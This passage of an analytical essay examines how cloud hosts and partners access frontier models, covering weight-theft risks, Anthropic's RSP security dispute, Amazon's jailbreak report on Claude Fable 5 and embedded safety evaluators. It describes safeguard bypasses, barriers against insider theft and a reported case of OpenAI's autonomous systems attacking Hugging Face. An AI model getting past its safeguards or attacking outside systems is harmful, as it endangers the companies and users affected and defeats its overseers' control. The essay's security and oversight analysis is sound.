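| Access logs | Large downloads and visits with no business reason | A photograph of a screen, or a lesson learned from a file the person was allowed to open |
| Outside audits | Missing logs, outdated lists and excessive permissions | Misuse that left no record |
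| Two-person approval | An employee acting alone | Two colleagues who agree, or who follow the same manager's order |

None of these measures can detect when someone uses knowledge they remember. An engineer who reads a file for a good reason and recalls it a year later leaves the same log entry as one who forgets it. Separate teams help most, because fewer people then have both the knowledge and a use for it. They cannot help if one person runs both kinds of work, as Mustafa Suleyman reportedly did at Microsoft.

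A host could make engineers who have seen a lab's model wait six months before working on a rival one. Many details would be obsolete by then, but the broader lessons about data and scale would still be useful. The host might also prefer a residuals clause, which would let its engineers use what they remember.

It is not publicly known whether Amazon or Google separates the staff who host Claude from its own model developers. Both have a commercial reason to do so, since they need labs to trust them.

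### Did Anthropic promise to resist its own hosts?

In November 2025 a public argument began over whether Anthropic could protect Claude from the companies that host it. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post by Oliver Habryka on LessWrong, which he runs, argued that Anthropic had promised this protection but could not provide it.

The promise was in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The version then in force required some models to meet the ASL-3 standard, which meant being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic included "corporate espionage teams" among those attackers.

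Habryka reasoned that Claude's weights were in many ordinary data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and, more recently, Microsoft. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, a competent team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines and could extract the weights. Anthropic was therefore not protected against a group on its own list. Habryka did not think Anthropic was being especially reckless, and estimated a chance of about 6% that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year.

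Two Anthropic employees replied under the post. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, wrote that the ASL-3 protections covered all of the company's cloud environments. Holden Karnofsky wrote that the threat was outside the policy's scope because a May 2025 update had excluded "sophisticated insiders". The policy defined these as insiders who had, or could request, access to "systems that process model weights".

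Habryka's reading fits the text better. The definition could cover a cloud company's employee if "insider" included people outside Anthropic, but the list of attackers referred to "internal employees". In its changelog, Anthropic justified the exclusion by saying that only a small number of "employees" might be able to steal a model. Few readers would take that word to include an Amazon executive. Karnofsky said he did not know why Anthropic had worded the definition as it did, and offered to press for clearer wording.

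Karnofsky then narrowed the exclusion to people authorised to access the weights. Staff who could reach the machines but lacked that authorisation were still in scope. He had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against them, though he did not know all the details. After that, the disagreement was mostly about whether a host's staff could extract the weights.

Neither side proved its case on that point. A commenter defended the cloud providers by citing Nitro and NCC Group's finding of "no gaps" that would undermine AWS's security claims. Habryka replied that ordinary data-centre hardware has a long history of failing against attackers with physical access. TEE.fail, published a few weeks earlier, supports this for some hardware, but nobody has publicly shown that its attack works on the machines that run Claude. An AWS executive might not need a physical attack if the Bedrock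 team can read the files it loads.

Habryka was probably wrong about Microsoft at the time, because Anthropic reportedly still ran the models that Microsoft sold. The objection became more relevant in 2026, when Azure machines began hosting Claude.

Several people thought the scenario absurd because a theft would be a serious crime and could harm the host far more than it helped. That is a good reason to think a theft unlikely, but it does not answer the charge that Anthropic broke its policy, because Anthropic had promised protection against certain kinds of attacker whether or not they had a strong motive.

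In the same exchange, Karnofsky wrote that he did not think "thousands of people at our partners have authorized access to model weights". He added that any outsiders covered by the definition would be fewer than those inside Anthropic. Habryka was surprised that anyone at a cloud company had such access. Karnofsky's comment is the closest any Anthropic employee has come in public to saying that some cloud staff may access Claude's weights, but it was informal and does not describe any contract.

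Anthropic has since removed the disputed wording, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does not list the attackers its security must resist. Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections and separately makes recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that theft will not help individuals or small teams cause a catastrophe. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that some of these recommendations were firm commitments in the earlier policy. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on December 2, 2026.

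Habryka's charge of a broken promise therefore applies to the old policy, though the underlying risk remains. For AI that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends security roughly equal to level 4 on the research organisation RAND's five-level scale. At that level, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing where it is available. But Anthropic adds that developers under a credible shared safety regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". If Google, Microsoft and Amazon joined such a regime, a lab could follow the recommendation without protecting its model weights from them.

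### A fault one month before launch

Hosts work on models that are not yet on general sale. LiteLLM's *Amazon Bedrock Mantle* lists Claude Mythos Preview among the models that Mantle serves, although Anthropic offered that model only to selected organisations. The duties in a job advertisement for the Mantle team, reposted by AbilityLinks, include helping to "integrate new model architectures".

Suppose a lab plans to launch a model next month, and an engineer at the host finds that it outputs nonsense when given very long documents, but only on the host's chips. Nobody knows yet that the cause is the host's software, which stores certain intermediate values in an 8-bit format with a maximum of 448. In one layer, long documents produce values of around 900. The software cuts these to 448, and the error spreads through the remaining layers.

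With no barriers, the engineer records the values in every layer and compares them with a correct run from the lab. The values first differ in layer 61. The engineer switches that layer to a 16-bit format, and the model works by the end of the afternoon. By then the engineer has seen the number of layers, their widths and the inference code, and could have copied the weights. The engineer also knows the launch date and has had plenty of time to test what the model can do.

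Organisational barriers slow the partner's engineer down a little. The engineer is on the list of named staff and asks for four hours of access, and a colleague approves the request. A special tool displays the recorded values but blocks downloads, and it logs every file the engineer opens. The repair takes until the next day. Stealing the weights would now be difficult and would probably leave a trace. But the engineer still knows the model's dimensions and has learned that one kind of layer needs a more precise number format. A team building a similar model could use that lesson, and the log would record only an authorised person doing an assigned job.

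With confidential computing, the engineer can send test documents, read the nonsense the model returns, measure response times and check how much memory it uses, but cannot see the values inside its layers. The lab could release the key to a version of the program with debugging switched on, but that would defeat the purpose of the seal. It could also supply a copy of the model with random numbers in place of the weights. That would help the engineer diagnose a memory shortage, but it might never reproduce this fault, which depends on the real weights.

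The lab's engineers therefore have to find the cause on identical chips that they control. They change the loading program, both companies compile it and compare the results, and the lab approves the new fingerprint and withdraws the old one. This might take a week, which is a long time in the month before a launch. The host's engineer may learn only that the new version works. But if the repair requires changing the host's chip software, the lab will have to tell the engineer that one layer needs 16-bit numbers, and the engineer will remember it.

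## What does partner access mean for safety?

Once a host's engineers have an unreleased model working, the host can release it to users even if the lab hasn't finished checking it. Microsoft and OpenAI created a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models before they reach users. In a 2023 account of its safety policies, Microsoft wrote that the companies had established the board's procedures in 2021 and defined capability thresholds that trigger a review. The review was to come before a model's "first release or downstream deployment" and included finding out what the model could do. Microsoft said the companies had used the process for several frontier models, including GPT-4.

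### The GPT-4 test in India

In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's clearance, according to a New Yorker investigation published on April 7, 2026. Its reporters, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. According to a summary in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, they wrote that OpenAI had advised against the test and that the users did not know they were trying GPT-4.

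In February 2023, Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported that Microsoft had publicly tested the chatbot in India in November 2022, under the code name "Sidney", and that complaints were already on record. Semafor pointed out at the time that Microsoft had not mentioned the test at first. When the chatbot launched more widely that February, it behaved erratically in long conversations, and Microsoft limited them to five turns.

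The New Yorker's account and Microsoft's statement that GPT-4 went through the review could both be true. The board may have examined the model before the 2023 launch but not before the test. Microsoft may also have thought that a trial in one country was not a "first release", though it seems to have been one, since members of the public were using the model.

The test also comes up in accounts of why OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Windows Central relayed a report that Altman had not shared the information about it, and noted that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations.

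The episode matters for safety even though the rude chatbot did little lasting harm. A small trial can be a sensible way to find faults before a large launch, but it only makes a product safer if someone acts on the results. In this case, the trial produced complaints about three months before the launch, but similar faults were still there when the wider public got the chatbot.

Restricting who can read a model's files would not have prevented the test. According to Lokmat Times, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that only a few teams at Microsoft could see the code and weights of OpenAI's models, but a few teams are enough to put a model into a search engine that millions of people use. The AGI clause would not have prevented the test either, since it applied only to much more capable systems.

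A lab has more control if it operates the model itself, as Anthropic does for Claude on Microsoft's machines. The partner then needs the lab's cooperation for every launch. If the partner has the weights and working code, the lab has to rely on contract terms such as the unexplained "safety guardrails" condition in Microsoft's licence.

### More holders, more ways to lose a model

A simple calculation shows how the risk of theft grows with each extra holder of a model's weights. Suppose, purely for illustration, that every holder has a 2% chance of losing them in a given year, and that the chances are independent. With n holders, the chance of at least one theft is

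1 − 0.98ⁿ,

which is 2% for one holder, 5.9% for three and 9.6% for five.

Hosts that use the same chips may share a flaw, and a large cloud company may protect a model better than the lab could. A lab without enough data centres of its own needs at least one host, so it may be choosing between one host and three.

Attackers also target organisations that check models for safety. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and ran up a large bill on public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

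A dangerous ability can also spread without anyone sharing weights. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic's model for finding software flaws, grew from 12 launch partners to include about 40 more US companies. Anthropic then gave the US government a list of 111 further organisations, many of them overseas, and the government approved it. The Washington Post reported that Anthropic later added about 50 more. The total is roughly 213 organisations if none is counted twice.

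One of the late additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that US officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had asked Anthropic to cut off a global telecommunications company, and that Anthropic quickly did so. The company named in press accounts has said there is no basis for linking it to China. The main advantage of API access over copied weights or remembered methods is that a lab can withdraw it, as this case shows.

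### More companies at the frontier

Know-how creates a different problem, because it can turn a customer into another developer of frontier models. A lab can delay a dangerous system by waiting if no one else can build it. But if its partner also knows how, the lab may lose its lead by waiting without preventing the system from being built. Any agreement to slow down would also have to include the partner.

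Anthropic treats the spread of methods as a concern. Before METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A lab also has commercial reasons to say this, so the redactions do not show how much the information would have helped anyone.

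Keeping methods secret may also delay rivals only briefly. If rivals usually publish comparable methods within months, as DeepSeek did after o1, letting a partner see the lab's methods speeds up the competition only slightly. The argument is weaker for lessons that require an expensive failed training run, because far fewer companies can afford one.

Having several capable companies also benefits safety, because customers are less exposed if one supplier fails or withdraws. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that, after falling out with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models and would not depend on one provider again.

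A second host for the same model protects against a power failure or a dispute with a cloud company, but not against a fault in the model or a government order to withdraw it. Protection against those problems comes from having more than one developer. Only a partner with rights and staff like those Nadella claimed for Microsoft could keep a model going after its developer collapsed.

Partners can also find faults that the lab has missed, often using only the model's outputs. Sharing outputs therefore brings much of the safety benefit without most of the lasting risk, which comes from sharing weights and methods.

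### Amazon's report on Fable

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model for general use. Anthropic had considered models of this class too dangerous to release because of their hacking skills, so it gave Fable safeguards against misuse. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had told the government about the launch several times and the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

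Researchers at Amazon soon found a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards, that produced information an attacker might use. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call he had scheduled for another reason. They encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every lab's frontier models.

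The two sides gave conflicting accounts of the next day. An administration official told Axios that officials had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern Time, gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and offered no details of the threat. Shortly after 5 p.m., the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed approval before making either model available abroad or to any foreign national, even one living in the United States. Anthropic had no effective way to check its users' nationality, and the rule also applied to its own foreign employees. By about 10 p.m., it had taken both models offline.

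By the next day, the Wall Street Journal had identified Amazon's researchers as the source of the jailbreak, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026).

Amazon's report probably triggered the controls, but it was not the only cause. At least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, and that the growing list of Mythos users had already damaged officials' trust in Anthropic.

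Anthropic objected that a "narrow potential jailbreak" was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new frontier models from launching. It also said that the technique was simple, that other companies' models could produce the same information, and that the finding did not reveal a flaw in Fable's safety systems.

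Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of question that software defenders normally ask. Kahn (2026) reported her view that the model's value to defenders outweighed the risk from attackers. Dozens of security executives made a similar case in an open letter. Chris Wysopal, who signed the letter and co-founded the security company Veracode, said the normal response to a jailbreak was to tell the model's developer and let it fix the problem.

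A source familiar with the government's thinking replied that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that the controls would never have happened if the company had acted to fix the problem or pause access. An official said that Mythos was more dangerous than earlier models and that other models did not surpass it. Amazon's report is not public, so outsiders can't fully judge whether the jailbreak unlocked the abilities that made Mythos unusual or only ordinary help with code.

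### Did Amazon use special access?

Amazon had better access to Anthropic's technology than an ordinary customer. It runs Claude on Bedrock and was one of the first companies to receive Mythos Preview. But Herrera and Nolan say the researchers tested the "newly released" Fable, and Roytburg also says the tests came after the launch. Moussouris's account suggests that the researchers worked by asking the model questions. Such tests did not require weights, code or an unreleased model.

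Ordinary product access is the best explanation, though neither company has publicly confirmed which route the researchers used. Axios' sources said the researchers had managed to "access portions of" Mythos, which might suggest another route. But Fable is a version of Mythos with added safeguards, so the sources probably meant that the researchers had gained some of Mythos's abilities by getting past those safeguards.

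An independent researcher could have found the same jailbreak but would not have had the influence that got Amazon on a call with the White House two days later.

That influence makes a partner a powerful but unreliable check on a lab. Amazon is Anthropic's investor, reseller and competitor. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, told Roytburg that Amazon would often see Anthropic as the enemy. Another analyst, Dion Hinchcliffe, said that a setback for the leading lab did not hurt Amazon much. But Roytburg wrote that Anthropic accounted for more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter, which gave Amazon a strong reason to keep quiet. Amazon said only that governments often consult it on security risks and that it does not share the details.

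Amazon's finding could be correct even if its motive was bad. The greater concern is that a company that profits from a model can choose which of the model's faults to report. No public evidence suggests that Amazon had to report this one, and it did so after the model had been released to the public.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Before 2026, outsiders who checked models for safety usually saw far less than the lab's closest partner. Microsoft was building a search engine on GPT-4 while outside experts tested the model before its launch. Those experts spent 10 to 40 hours each on the work, mostly for about $100 an hour, according to the Financial Times (2023).

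Testing a finished model also misses problems that arise earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that tests on the final version could not have caught it. Some risks also depend on the lab's monitoring and procedures, which outside testers cannot see.

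Anthropic announced on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". The six-member team has company hardware and a place to work. Its access to internal tools and systems is close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), but it can redact non-public information.

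METR has already used this freedom to disagree with Anthropic. It read a private version of Anthropic's August report, along with other confidential data, for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Few commercial partners would have a reason to publish such a finding.

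The redactions limit how far anyone else can check METR's reasoning. In its separate assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, METR could publish its main conclusions, say that redactions had removed important evidence, and list the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. The public still has to trust METR about what the redacted evidence showed.

OpenAI took a narrower approach. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, and on November 16 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the project, the assessors can use model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

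METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can sample checkpoints from the run and read its monitoring records. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to find out whether training encourages models to subvert human control and whether anyone would notice. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) sets out the plan. Goodfire studies models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to a contractor's.

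Transluce published its terms in the most detail. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, which OpenAI withholds from customers. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce accepts no payment. It may report which requests OpenAI refused, but it may not publish results about internal-only models. Those results go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, along with the rest of the unredacted findings.

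The table compares these arrangements with Microsoft's position as a licensee.

| | Microsoft as OpenAI's licensee | METR at Anthropic | The assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | Included in the October 2025 terms; unclear since April 2026 | Internal access close to that of Anthropic's risk team | Selected models and checkpoints |
| A copy of the weights | Licensed | No public sign of one | No public sign of one |
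| Confidential training methods | Included in the October 2025 terms; unclear since April 2026 | Extensive non-public data | Records needed for the agreed task |
| Right to publish | None known | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions; Transluce cannot publish on internal-only models |
| What the lab may refuse | Disputed, as with o1 | Publication of non-public details | Further access, named staff and publication of confidential details |
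| Duration | Models and products through 2032 | Ongoing, under Anthropic's pledge | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |

A licensee can have deeper and much longer access to the technology, while an evaluator may see more evidence of how a model misbehaves. A licensee's engineer preparing a launch needs to know a model's dimensions and memory use but has little reason to read thousands of transcripts for signs of deception. If the engineer found such signs in an unreleased model, a confidentiality clause might prevent the licensee from telling anyone outside the two companies.

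### Can the evaluators do the job?

Critics of OpenAI's programme say it falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

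Transluce agrees that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI replied, according to NPR, that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to people who are not on the list. But on December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits on access might keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

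Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, criticized Anthropic's arrangement before it began, arguing that METR had too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. METR's published disagreement in November is some evidence against the charge that it would go along with Anthropic. The concern about authority remains, because METR can publish a warning but needs Anthropic's consent for access.

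Evaluators also have to work more slowly than Amazon did. In its principles for outside assessors, OpenAI asks for time to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. The delay keeps dangerous techniques from attackers while the lab fixes the model, but it also gives the lab some control over when the public finds out.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may "not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the lab's decisions. Large commercial partners seldom lack influence, because a lab that needs their money and data centres has to listen to their complaints, whether about safety or anything else.
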